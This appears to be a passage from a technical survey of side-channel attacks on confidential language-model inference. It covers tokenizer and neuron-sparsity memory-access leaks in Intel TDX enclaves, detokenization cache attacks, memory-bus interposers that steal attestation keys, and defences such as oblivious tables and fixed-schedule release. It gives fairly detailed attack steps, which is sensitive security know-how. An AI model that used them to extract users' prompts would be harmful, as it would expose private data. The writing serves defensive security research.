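Automatic reuse would also let the host learn something about the questions. If ten of them begin with the same passage, the last nine need less prefill than the first, so the host can see that they belong together. A question that the evaluator repeats word for word would stand out even more. To avoid this, the server can compute the cache for the common instructions before the first question arrives, reuse only that cache for every question, and compute everything after the instructions from scratch.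 Every question then saves the same amount of work, so the host can't use the saving to tell which question the model is answering.

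## Hiding memory accesses from the machine that hosts the enclave

A host can only guess at the text from message sizes and reply times. If it also tracks which parts of memory the enclave uses, it can often read the prompt directly. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 against language models running inside Intel TDX, without breaking the encryption or attaching anything to the machine.

### What the host sees of encrypted memory

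A computer manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the processor copies data into its caches in lines of 64 bytes, so each page holds 64 lines. Encryption doesn't hide which line a program is using, because the host assigns physical memory to every virtual machine and shares the processor's caches with the enclave.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found four usable signals on Intel TDX and built the tool TDXRay around them. One signal reveals accesses to whole pages of memory. Intel lets the host temporarily block an enclave's pages, for example while moving a running virtual machine to another computer. When the enclave tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses it and reports the page to the host. By keeping all but one page blocked, a malicious host can list, in order, the pages a program uses.

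The other three signals work on single cache lines. The host cannot read the enclave's data, but trying to read it takes measurably longer if the enclave has recently used that line. A processor feature for grouping memory operations cancels the group if the enclave has recently used the line, which gives a clearer yes-or-no signal. An instruction meant to save power can wake the host's program whenever the enclave touches a chosen line. All three Xeon processors the team tested were vulnerable. These signals depend on Intel's hardware, while a related tool, SNPeek, examines AMD's SEV-SNP.

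### How a table lookup spells out the prompt

A tokenizer usually stores its vocabulary in a hash map, which spreads the entries over thousands of short lists. To find a piece of text, the program computes the list's number from the text, then reads that list's entries one by one until it finds a match. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" belongs to list 2,813, where the first entry is "PAINT" and the second is "Hello". An observer who knows where each entry sits in memory sees the program read the first entry, then the second, and stop, and can conclude that the text was "Hello".

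Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so identifying one takes about log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. The entries fill 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page, so an attacker who sees only the page still has about log₂ 59 ≈ 5.9 bits of uncertainty. The cache line usually narrows this to one or two entries, and the list that the program was following often shows which one it was looking up.

Many tokenizers look up far more pieces than they use. For the prompt "Please reverse 'dlroW olleH'", the program looked up dozens of fragments such as "le", "ea" and "ase re". These clutter the trace, but it still includes a run of successful lookups that spells the whole prompt in order. Lee and colleagues show that tokenizers with a separate table of merges leak in a similar way. If the program looks up the pair "_" and "B" and later looks up pairs containing "_B", the observer knows that the first two pieces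 merged.

A protected GPU doesn't hide the tokenizer's memory accesses from the host, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. Moving the tokenizer onto the GPU would hide them, but Lee and colleagues found that this made tokenization 632 times slower. This is because each step of tokenization depends on the one before, and a GPU is fast only when it can do many similar steps at once.

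### What TDXRay recovered

Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, inside a TDX virtual machine with one processor core and 8 GB of memory. They tested the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. The tokenizer and the model ran on the CPU.

The main experiment used 500 single-sentence questions from a public collection, and the enclave processed each question only once. After TDXRay had turned the memory trace into fragments of text, a small commercial language model picked out the part that looked like the prompt. The team scored each result by

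similarity = 1 − d / max(length of original, length of recovered text),

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If the original were "I have an itchy rash" and the attack recovered "I have an itchy nose", three of the 20 characters would be wrong and the score would be 85%.

In a second experiment, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses, US Social Security numbers and card details. An item counted as stolen only if it appeared exactly in the attack's raw output.

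| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Average tokenizing time during the attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

These results are much better than those of any attack on message sizes, and they required no guess about the subject. Users would hardly notice the delay.

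Before reading anyone's prompt, the attacker has to find where the tokenizer's entries sit in physical memory. The attacker sends prompts that repeat a known token and looks for the page whose use rises with the number of repetitions. Because llama.cpp arranges its entries the same way every time, finding one token on a page locates all the others on that page. At about 10 seconds for each of 2,175 pages, this took roughly six hours for Llama 3.2, during which the service ran about ten times slower. These locations stay valid until the program restarts. The paper also outlines a way to test many tokens together, which would cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to about 120.

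The attack needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies that adapt an open model usually keep its public vocabulary, so the attack can work even if the adapted weights are secret. A private vocabulary built from scratch would defeat the attack in its present form, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such vocabularies rare.

The accuracy figures apply only if the preparation has succeeded. They also come from one small virtual machine, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a busy server where several users' prompts overlap. The team did not attack a service with a GPU. They make a strong argument that it would be equally exposed, because the same kind of tokenizer would still run on the CPU, but a production service may use another library with a different table. They also did not attack the conversion of answers back into text, although *SparSEEty* says in its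 comparison of attacks that TDXRay recovers answers too.

### Reading the weights that a model skips

An enclave with a leak-free tokenizer can still reveal text if the model accesses different memory for different tokens. Some serving programs save time by skipping the weights of neurons (the model's computing units) that a token doesn't activate. *SparSEEty* showed that the host can recover text by observing which weights the program skips.

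The attack targeted PowerInfer, a program that works this way, running on CPUs inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. In the tested models, one neuron's weights take up 6 to 8 kilobytes, which is more than a page, so monitoring page accesses can show whether a neuron was active. Fifteen neurons have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible on-off patterns, in principle just enough to distinguish the 32,000 tokens of the smallest vocabulary. In practice, some tokens produce the same pattern, so the attack monitored up to 100 first-layer neurons whose activity best distinguished tokens.

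The attacker also needs a copy of the model. It runs the copy on the text recovered so far, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, and takes the first one that would produce the observed pattern. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five collections of prompts, this method recovered prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match. Observing the patterns slowed the service by only 3.7–7.2%.

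Private fine-tuning gave little protection. An attack that used only the public base models still scored at least 0.98 on four of five models with small secret adaptations once it watched 200 neurons. Moving the most active half of the neurons to a GPU lowered the attack's score on the model OPT to 0.03 but left three other models fully readable.

SparSEEty finds the weights by watching the enclave load them from disk, so it does not need to send prompts to the service. This suits a model owner who hosts a confidential evaluation and has the weights but may be unable to submit prompts. The simplest defence is to switch off the skipping, which can reduce speed by up to half. Running the whole model on a protected GPU also stops the attack.

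### Recovering answers from the return journey

After the model chooses a token, the server looks up the token's text in another table. In *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues attacked this lookup on ordinary laptops and desktops, not in enclaves. Two of them, Weiss and Mirsky, had also worked on the 2024 token-length attack, and the group reused its method of translating a list of symbols into text.

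The attacker is an ordinary program on the same processor core. It detects when the tokenizer library starts converting a token, then measures which of 64 groups of cache lines the conversion disturbs. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each group corresponds to about 500 tokens, and measurement noise makes them even harder to tell apart. A classifier that used one measurement at a time identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The attack therefore sorts the measurements into 64 symbols and uses a language model trained to find the most plausible text for each sequence of symbols.

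Another language model judged 57–87% of reconstructions of whole answers from a general chat collection to have the same meaning as the original, depending on the model, library and machine. It sometimes accepted poor matches, such as a reconstruction that began with "Cyanobacteria and fungi" where the original discussed fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

These figures also come from measurements that the team collected separately and matched to existing text. In a live attack on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers, success on the first 32 tokens of an answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test. A newer processor reduced the controlled-test figure to 32–38%.

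The method would not transfer directly to an enclave, because it detects the start of each conversion through library code that the attacker and victim share. But a malicious host can see accesses to individual cache lines. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that each entry in llama.cpp's conversion table takes 40 bytes, so a 64-byte line covers fewer than two entries, compared with hundreds of tokens per group in the laptop attack. They expect answers to be about as exposed as prompts.

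Weiss and colleagues also review attacks on the embedding table, which converts token numbers into the lists of numbers the model computes with. Other attacks they review target the choice of experts in models that send each token through only a few of their specialised parts.

| Target | What it reveals | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's vocabulary table | Prompts | Intel TDX enclave |
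| Weights of active neurons | Prompts and answers | Intel TDX enclave, CPU inference |
| Table that turns token numbers into text | Answers | Ordinary laptops and desktops |
| Embedding table on the CPU or in shared memory | Tokens in prompts or answers | Ordinary machines |
| Choice of experts | Prompts and answers | Ordinary machines |

When a service keeps its whole model on a protected GPU, the two text tables are the main concern because both normally stay on the CPU.

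### Making every lookup look the same

A data-oblivious lookup makes memory accesses that look the same whichever table entry it seeks. The obvious method is to read the entire table each time and keep only the matching entry. If each of 128,256 entries takes 64 bytes, one lookup reads 8.2 MB, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds at 20 GB per second. Lee and colleagues measured about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1, so tokenizing would take more than 6 milliseconds per token. An H100 GPU takes about 0.04 milliseconds to process a token during prefill.

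Oblivious RAM achieves the same effect with fewer reads. In the tree-based kind, the program assigns every entry to a random path through a binary tree. A lookup reads the whole path, then moves the entry to a new random path, so the host sees only a series of random paths, even when the program looks up the same entry twice. The program must also hide its record of each entry's path, which requires further lookups of the same kind.

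Square-root oblivious RAM, an older method, shuffles the table in a secret order and adds some dummy entries. The program keeps a short list, the stash, of the entries it has read since the last shuffle. For each lookup it scans the whole stash, then does one of two things:

- If the entry is not in the stash, it reads the entry's slot in the shuffled table.
- If the entry is already there, it reads an unused dummy slot instead.

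The program therefore never reads the same slot twice between shuffles, so the host cannot distinguish a repeated word from a new one. But when the stash is full, the program has to shuffle the whole table again.

Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge tables together contain about 408,000 entries. The usual stash size is the square root of the number of entries, here 639, so at 15.5 lookups per token the program would have to reshuffle all the entries every 41 tokens.

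### Whether the price is acceptable

Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in a tree-based oblivious map and compared it with a standard hash map. The oblivious map was 52 to 369 times slower, depending on how much space each entry had. They call the overhead acceptable because the map still took only microseconds per token. For short prompts, they say, running the model takes up most of the total time. They expect long prompts to need a more efficient method.

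Lee and colleagues cite the same slowdown as evidence that this defence is impractical. In their own test, a tree-based scheme made the whole tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Users waited 3.1 times as long for the first token on average, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

Hornetz and colleagues timed only the map, on a desktop processor, as it converted 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text into numbers, whereas Lee and colleagues timed a complete service with an H100 GPU. In that service, finding the tokens takes many more lookups than converting them, and the GPU finishes its work quickly. If an oblivious lookup takes 5 microseconds and each token needs 15.5 lookups, the lookups for a 200-token prompt take about 16 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. For a 10,000-token prompt they take 0.78 seconds, nearly twice the 0.4 seconds that prefill takes.

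So Hornetz and colleagues are right about short questions, and Lee and colleagues about long documents on fast GPUs. Most confidential evaluations use short questions. Tokenizing 500 questions of 119 tokens each takes about 920,000 lookups, or roughly 18 seconds even at 20 microseconds per lookup.

OTRO, published by Lee and colleagues in June 2026, speeds up square-root oblivious RAM for services with long prompts. Square-root oblivious RAM made the tokenizer 114 times slower, but only 3.6 times slower when reshuffling was excluded. A tokenizer never changes its tables, so OTRO keeps many identical copies, each in its own secret order, and uses the others for lookups while it reshuffles one. It also enlarges the stash from 639 entries to 16,000 for Llama, so each copy lasts for about 1,000 tokens before it needs reshuffling. OTRO splits long prompts into chunks and tokenizes each chunk while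 the GPU processes the previous one.

| Measurement | OTRO compared with an ordinary tokenizer |
|---|---|
| First token, 2,000-word prompt, three models | 1.8–2.1 times the wait |
| First token, 100,000-word prompt, same models | 2.4–4.1% sooner |
| First token, Gemma 3 4B, prompts above 16,000 words | 1.4–1.9 times the wait |
| Requests per second at full load, Llama 3.1 8B | Within 2% |
| Time between answer tokens | Within about 2% |
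| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2–2.4 GB |

The three models in the first two rows are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. OTRO beats the ordinary tokenizer on very long prompts because it overlaps tokenizing with the GPU's work, and the same overlap would also speed up an unprotected tokenizer. Without the overlap, OTRO added 24–71% to the wait at 100,000 words. It fails on Gemma 3 4B because that model processes prompts faster than the CPU can reshuffle the copies.

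At 2,000 words the wait doubles, but it is still only about 260 milliseconds, according to Lee and colleagues. Under lighter loads with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the slowest 1% of requests waited up to 28% longer. Protecting answers is much easier, because the server converts only one token every few tens of milliseconds. A single tree-based table of 50–68 MB is enough.

### What an oblivious tokenizer still reveals

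An oblivious table hides which entry each lookup reads but not how many lookups there are. In Lee and colleagues' test set, knowing a prompt's length leaves about 47 candidates. The exact number of lookups reveals another 3.94 bits, which leaves about three. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups to round the number up to a multiple of 1,600, which reduces this extra leak to 0.01 bits. For Llama, the rounding takes at most about 92 milliseconds per prompt, and part of that can overlap with the GPU's work. The rounding does not hide the prompt's length.

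OTRO's proof covers the tables, but the surrounding program's memory accesses still depend on the text. The tokenizer keeps the pieces of a word in a small working area while merging them, and its accesses there can reveal the word's length and number of tokens. Lee and colleagues dismiss this leak because the host already knows the prompt's length, but that total does not give the length of each word, and the 2024 token-length attack shows what an attacker can do with a list of such lengths. For most words the working area fills only a few cache lines, so the host may get approximate lengths at best. A service that needs strong protection should still give the working area a fixed size and access all of it every time.

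An operator also has to remove shortcuts elsewhere in the tokenizer. Lee and colleagues switched off a cache of recently merged words, because whether a lookup hits or misses depends on the prompt. They also disabled an option in Llama's tokenizer that skips merging when a whole word is in the vocabulary.

### Tokenizing elsewhere, or changing the machine

The user's device can run the tokenizer instead. It sends token numbers inside the encrypted message, the enclave passes them to the GPU, and the device turns the returned numbers back into text. Neither text table is on the server. The device needs a copy of the vocabulary, which is public for most models. Llama's token numbers fit in 17 bits, so 3 bytes can hold any of them. If every number takes 3 bytes, the size of the message reveals only how many tokens it contains.

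This works only if the server never needs the text. The leak would return if a safety filter turned the token numbers back into words on the CPU, or if the embedding table were kept in ordinary memory. The enclave must also reject token numbers reserved for system use, and should do this by comparing numbers rather than searching a table. In a confidential evaluation, the evaluator can tokenize the questions before uploading them. Scoring a multiple-choice test only requires comparing token numbers, but scoring free text inside the enclave may require a data-oblivious table.

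A secret table layout adds almost no overhead but offers weaker protection. If llama.cpp arranged its entries at random on every start, finding one token would no longer reveal which others are on the same page. At 10 seconds per token, mapping all 128,256 would take about 15 days instead of six hours. But an attacker could map them much faster by testing many tokens at once, and common words matter most. Hugging Face's popular tokenizer library already randomises the layout of the table that turns token numbers back into text. In most of Weiss and colleagues' tests, their attack worked about as well on that library as on llama.cpp.

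Each restart forces the attacker to prepare again, but a daily restart would not be enough, because Weiss and colleagues needed only 250 specially written requests, or about six minutes, to learn a table well enough for their attack. An evaluation enclave that accepts prompts only from the evaluator is better protected, because TDXRay's preparation requires the attacker to send known text. The host could still learn part of the layout if it knew some of the evaluator's prompts in advance, such as standard instructions or public practice questions.

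Dedicated machines keep other customers' spying programs off the processor. Switching off the feature that lets two programs share a core also blocks the laptop attack, but according to Weiss and colleagues it reduces performance by 25–35%. Neither measure protects against a malicious host, which already controls the machine.

| Measure | Protection against the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenize on the user's device | Removes both text tables from the server | The server cannot inspect text without bringing the leak back |
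| Data-oblivious lookup | Hides which entry each lookup wants | Slower lookups, or 1.2–2.4 GB of memory with OTRO |
| Secret layout | Makes preparation longer | Very little |
| Frequent restarts | Make the attacker prepare again | Delay while the model reloads |
| Dedicated machine | None | Price of an unshared machine |
| Changes to the processor | Could remove particular signals | Requires new hardware |

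Hornetz and colleagues propose two hardware changes. Intel could let a virtual machine forbid the host from blocking its pages, since many services never need to move while running. The processor could also keep the host's and the enclave's versions of a cache line apart, so that one no longer disturbs the other. The team hasn't tested either idea, and current chips don't support them.

In the meantime, a monitor inside the enclave could check for an unusual number of page faults or cache misses. This might detect the six hours of preparation, when the service runs ten times slower. SparSEEty would be harder to detect because it slows the service by just a few per cent, and an alarm may come only after the host has read the prompt.

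A service whose model runs entirely on a protected GPU should tokenize on the user's device if it can, and use data-oblivious tables if it can't. A secret layout and a monitor are worth adding, but the operator should not promise confidentiality based on either.

### When a rival holds the machine

All these defences assume that the enclave's encryption and attestation work. Three attacks in autumn 2025 showed that somebody with physical access can defeat both by placing a small device between a memory module and its slot.

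The encrypted data passing through that slot can still leak information. Lee and colleagues note that Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who can make the enclave handle known data can record the resulting bytes in a dictionary and later use it to look up secret values.

WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally at first, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Battering RAM defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

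Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines. According to The Hacker News, these included secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap, simple attack that takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner usually has.

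A stolen attestation key is worse than a side channel because it lets the attacker imitate an enclave. A model's owner who hosts an evaluation and has extracted such a key can run an ordinary program that copies everything it receives, and sign a statement that the agreed code is running in a genuine enclave. The evaluator finds the signature valid and encrypts the questions with a key the owner holds. Neither padding nor an oblivious tokenizer would help, since the owner can decrypt the questions. TEE.fail used stolen CPU keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection in a similar way, running AI workloads with no enclave.

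The chip makers do not plan to close this gap, because their security guarantees exclude physical attacks. AMD announces no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel (2025) likewise treats TEE.fail as out of scope. Intel does offer a memory-integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

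The practical answer is to control who can touch the machine. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control during attestation, so that users can judge how well those machines are physically protected. An evaluator should check that the attestation comes from a particular machine in a guarded building, because an Intel processor in the rival's own laboratory could also produce a valid signature. If the model's owner and the evaluator distrust each other, neither should house the machine. A third party can house it in a facility that both accept, but the enclave still needs the same defences against the host, because the third party's staff could trace memory accesses in software.

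## Releasing results on a fixed schedule

Even with a leak-free tokenizer, an enclave sends its results at times that depend on how long the computation took. Constant-time batching, or fixed-schedule release, removes this signal by setting the time and size of every message in advance. The term "constant-time" is slightly misleading, because the computation time can vary between runs as long as the results are released on schedule.

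### What each schedule hides, and from whom

The simplest schedule has a single release. Before an evaluation starts, the parties announce that the enclave will send one message of 4,096 bytes at noon. The enclave runs the test, pads and encrypts the result, and waits. At noon an eavesdropper sees a message whose time and size were already public. But if the GPU finishes at 11:40, the host can see that, and a neighbour on shared hardware may notice too. When Song and colleagues timed memory reads from another GPU, their probe distinguished half-second intervals of generation from idle ones with a score of 0.888, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

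To hide the amount of work as well, the enclave can apply work padding to whole batches. It starts a batch of, say, 50 questions together, generates one token for each at every step, and continues until all 50 have reached the cap. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) explains that ordinary servers refill each finished answer's place immediately so that short requests don't queue behind long ones. The total running time then depends on the lengths of the answers.

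Chat users want to read a response as the model writes it, so holding the text until the end suits them poorly. The server can instead send one fixed-size message at a regular interval, such as every 60 milliseconds, and send a dummy message when no text is ready. Carlini and Nasr proposed this method for speculative decoding. An eavesdropper can still see when the stream stops, so every stream also needs the same number of messages.

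| Schedule | Network eavesdropper | Neighbour on shared hardware | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sealed result | Learns nothing from size or timing | May sense when the work stops | Sees when the work stops |
| One message per tick, same number of ticks | Learns nothing from size or timing | May sense when the work stops | Sees each step on the GPU |
| Batches in step, then one sealed result | Learns nothing from size or timing | Sees the same run length for any answers | Sees the same number of steps for any answers |

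The schedule in the last row gives the strongest protection, but only if speculative decoding is off and all prompts in a batch are padded to the same length, because longer prompts take longer to prefill. None of the schedules hides memory addresses.

### Why a deadline is needed

Answers that run for the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem on a cloud server that had to send network packets at exact moments. A hardware timer could go off at the right processor cycle, but the program it triggered could start late because interrupts were switched off, the processor's caches held other data, other programs were using the memory bus, or the processor had changed its clock speed. The typical delay was tens of nanoseconds, and the longest was tens of microseconds. Some of these delays depend on what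 else the machine is computing, so they can reveal information about secrets.

With language models, the timing differences can reach milliseconds. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how the duration of a step depends on the "shape" of the batch: how many requests it contains, how many tokens the server processes for each, and how many it processed in earlier steps.

A deadline absorbs all of this variation. If the work takes time T and the deadline is D, the release time is

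max(T, D).

If the computation time T never exceeds the deadline D, the result is always released at D, so the release time reveals nothing about the secret, however much T varies.

Pacer applies the same idea to each packet. Its program wakes 35 microseconds before a packet is due, prepares it, and waits in a loop until it is time to send it. Doing this for each packet would be too slow, so the program sends all the packets due within the same 120 microseconds together. Delays of this size hardly matter for a model that takes tens of milliseconds per token.

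The waiting loop can itself leak a little timing information. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) shows that a program waiting in a simple loop can leave only when it checks the clock. If each pass takes u processor cycles, the exact release time reveals when the program entered the loop, up to a multiple of u. These differences in release time are far too small to see across the internet, but a host can measure time more finely.

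The choice of D matters more. The same paper times many runs, excludes a small fraction of extreme cases, and sets D to the longest time left. A deadline set this way will sometimes be too early, and *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) warns that exceeding the padded time may open new channels. Yan and Zhang had this problem when they delayed cache hits to look like misses. They used the 97th percentile of miss times as the target. Targets that added less delay left differences among the slowest replies that an attacker could exploit.

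Sun and Xiao use the shapes of the steps a cache miss would have needed to predict how long it would have taken, then release the reply at a slightly randomised time. On eight servers, this kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected cache sharing and added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile wait for the first token. An attacker's estimated advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. With a good prediction, a deadline can therefore reduce throughput only slightly and add little delay. However, this system hides cache hits only from customers and, like Yan and Zhang's, requires trust in the machine that does the work.

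### What a missed deadline reveals

Suppose the work misses the deadline, which happens with probability p. The enclave still sends a message of the usual size at the usual time, but the message contains a notice that the result is not ready. The enclave then discards the late result. An eavesdropper sees nothing unusual, while the recipient, who can decrypt the notice, learns only that the run did not finish in time.

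Let M be 1 if the deadline is missed and 0 otherwise. The argument that bounded the leak from allowed answer lengths applies to M as well:

I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S) ≤ H(M) = h(p),

where

h(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 1%, this is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. Over n releases the limit is n · h(p), so fewer releases help as much as a safer deadline.

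| Chance of missing each deadline | Limit for 1 release | Limit for 20 releases | Limit for 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.23 bits | 11 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 1.6 bits | 81 bits |
| 3% | 0.19 bits | 3.9 bits | 194 bits |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 14 bits | 722 bits |

The leak is usually smaller than this limit. If half of all possible secrets never cause a miss and the other half cause one 2% of the time, p is 1%, but the leak is h(0.01) − ½ · h(0.02), or about 0.01 bits. It reaches the limit of 0.08 bits only if the secret alone determines whether the run is late.

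In that case, almost all the leakage affects a few secrets. If one set of questions in 100 always runs late, a recipient who sees a miss can rule out the other 99. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues measured this unevenness in a defence that doubles the waiting time whenever a program misses its deadline. In a web browser, the defence cut an attacker's chance of having the right site among three guesses to 10.7% on average, but the attacker succeeded every time for the worst-protected sites, about 7% of the total. An operator should therefore look for inputs that always run late, as well as measuring p.

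The bound also assumes that a late result never leaves the enclave. If the server sends it as soon as it is ready, the exact delay reveals more. With m distinguishable delays, the limit rises to

h(p) + p · log₂ m,

which is about 0.15 bits for p = 1% and m = 100. The doubling rule is a compromise that does eventually deliver the result. It is a form of predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, introduced as a way to put a limit on what delayed outputs can reveal. If the possible release times are 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes after the start, one result reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

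A malicious host can cause misses because it decides how much processor time the enclave gets. By slowing the enclave until about half of all runs miss the deadline, it could raise the leakage limit to 1 bit per release, and it could learn more from reruns at other speeds. Running in step is a good defence because every set of questions then needs the same work, so a slowdown delays them all equally and the host learns nothing about the questions from a miss. The parties should still agree on how many reruns they allow.

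### A confidential evaluation

Consider an evaluation with 1,000 questions, a cap of 1,024 tokens per answer, and a mean answer length of 300 tokens. The enclave handles 50 questions at a time, and each step takes 30 milliseconds. Ignoring prefill, running in step takes

(1,000 / 50) × 1,024 × 0.03 seconds ≈ 614 seconds,

or about 10 minutes. With ideal scheduling, where a new question always takes the place of a finished one, the run takes

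(1,000 × 300 / 50) × 0.03 seconds = 180 seconds,

or 3 minutes. Hiding the lengths of the answers therefore uses 3.4 times as much machine time. The difference is about 7 minutes, which would cost $1.21 on a machine that rents for $10 an hour.

Thirty milliseconds per step is a realistic assumption. On a confidential Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured 16 milliseconds per token with 32 simultaneous requests to a 120-billion-parameter model, and 22 milliseconds with 64 requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured about 23 and 40 milliseconds for two smaller models on an older GPU. The run would take 7.5 minutes at 22 milliseconds per step and almost 14 minutes at 40.

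The parties wait about 10 minutes whether or not the enclave runs the questions in step. A release time that is safe for any set of answers has to allow for every answer reaching the cap, which takes 614 seconds even with ideal scheduling. The only difference is that running in step keeps the GPU busy for the whole period instead of leaving it free after 3 minutes.

Random variation between steps adds little, because it averages out. If step times vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the total over 20,480 steps has a standard deviation of

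10 milliseconds × √20,480 ≈ 1.4 seconds.

A margin of three standard deviations is about 4 seconds, or 0.7% of the run. Slowdowns that affect every step, such as a lower clock speed on a hot day, are a bigger risk, so the parties might schedule the release for 15 minutes after the start. They can measure p beforehand with public questions. At p = 1%, the single release leaks at most 0.08 bits, while releasing each of the 20 batches separately could leak 1.6 bits.

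### An interactive chat

Now suppose the same server streams answers to a person. Each tick has to be long enough for a single slow step, since no later steps can make up the lost time. A margin of three standard deviations is again 30 milliseconds, but the average step takes only 30 milliseconds, so the margin doubles the tick to 60 milliseconds.

A shorter tick wouldn't expose slow steps to an eavesdropper, because dummies would fill the gaps. But each dummy uses up a tick, and too many of them would end the stream before all the text was sent. The operator can reduce this risk by holding back the first few tokens as a reserve, which allows a shorter tick. The reserve soon runs out when a busy server makes every step slow, so the tick still has to be long enough for the busiest hour, and users at quiet times get text more slowly than the server could deliver it.

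| For a 300-token answer | Ordinary streaming | One message every 60 ms, 1,024 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| User receives the last word after | 9 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Stream ends after | 9 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Data sent, with 200 bytes of wrapping per message | 61 KB | 221 KB |

These times exclude the wait for the first token, which the server must also fix in advance. A modern connection can easily carry this much data. Even the slower text arrives fast enough to read, since *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts normal reading speed at about 200 milliseconds per word.

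The greater drawback appears when the user wants to reply. Someone who sends a follow-up question after 25 seconds reveals that the answer was short enough to read by then. Mehta and colleagues avoid this problem in their prototype by assuming that the timing of requests does not depend on when earlier responses finished, but in a chat it does. To hide the length of the answer, the user's program has to hold the next question until the stream ends. Ten exchanges therefore take at least 10 minutes, whereas without the schedule they would take a minute and a half of generation plus the user's reading and typing time.

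A user could choose a shorter stream before asking, for example 256 ticks, which would end after about 15 seconds. The observer would learn which length the user chose, as happens when only a few answer lengths are allowed. Mehta and colleagues suggest the same method for encrypted phone calls, where only the maximum duration picked before the call would leak. The method works less well if people choose short streams for one kind of question and long ones for another.

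Protection against the host delays users even more, because the server has to run chats in step but their questions arrive at different times. A batch of 1,024 steps takes 31 seconds, so on a single GPU a user may wait up to 31 seconds for the next batch to start. Staggering the batches on several GPUs shortens the wait if the operator has enough users to fill them or is willing to run dummy requests. None of these delays matters in an evaluation, because all the questions are ready at the start and nobody is waiting to read the answers.

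### What fixed schedules have cost elsewhere

Researchers have tested fixed schedules since the early 2010s as a defence against website fingerprinting, in which an observer recognises a web page from its encrypted traffic. BuFLO, an early design, sends packets of one size at a constant rate for at least a set time, but it leaks the size of any page that takes longer.

Its successors tried to provide more protection for the same amount of data. *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) presented Tamaraw, which keeps sending packets until the total reaches a multiple of a set number, so that pages of similar size look alike. CS-BuFLO adapts its sending rate to network congestion.

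| Defence | Extra data | Attacker's success | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 199% | At most 41.5%, 800 sites | Best possible |
| Tamaraw | 199% | At most 3.4%, 800 sites | Best possible |
| Tamaraw | 687% | At most 0.4%, 800 sites | Best possible |
| CS-BuFLO | 180% | 23.4%, 120 sites | One known attack |

The CS-BuFLO figures come from *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014), which also found that pages took about three times as long to load. These figures aren't directly comparable with the rest, because a better attack might exceed 23.4%, while the limits for BuFLO and Tamaraw hold for any attack in that experiment. At the same overhead, Tamaraw's limit is about a twelfth of BuFLO's. Cai and colleagues explain that BuFLO wastes data hiding the number of packets the user sends and does too little to hide the total the user receives. For a language model, too,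 hiding the length of the answer helps more than making the timing of the stream more regular.

*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) questioned whether any of these designs suited the anonymity network Tor, because they made delays two to three times as long as normal. The extra data is a smaller problem for language models than for web pages, which are large. The protected chat answer above needs only 160 KB more than the ordinary one.

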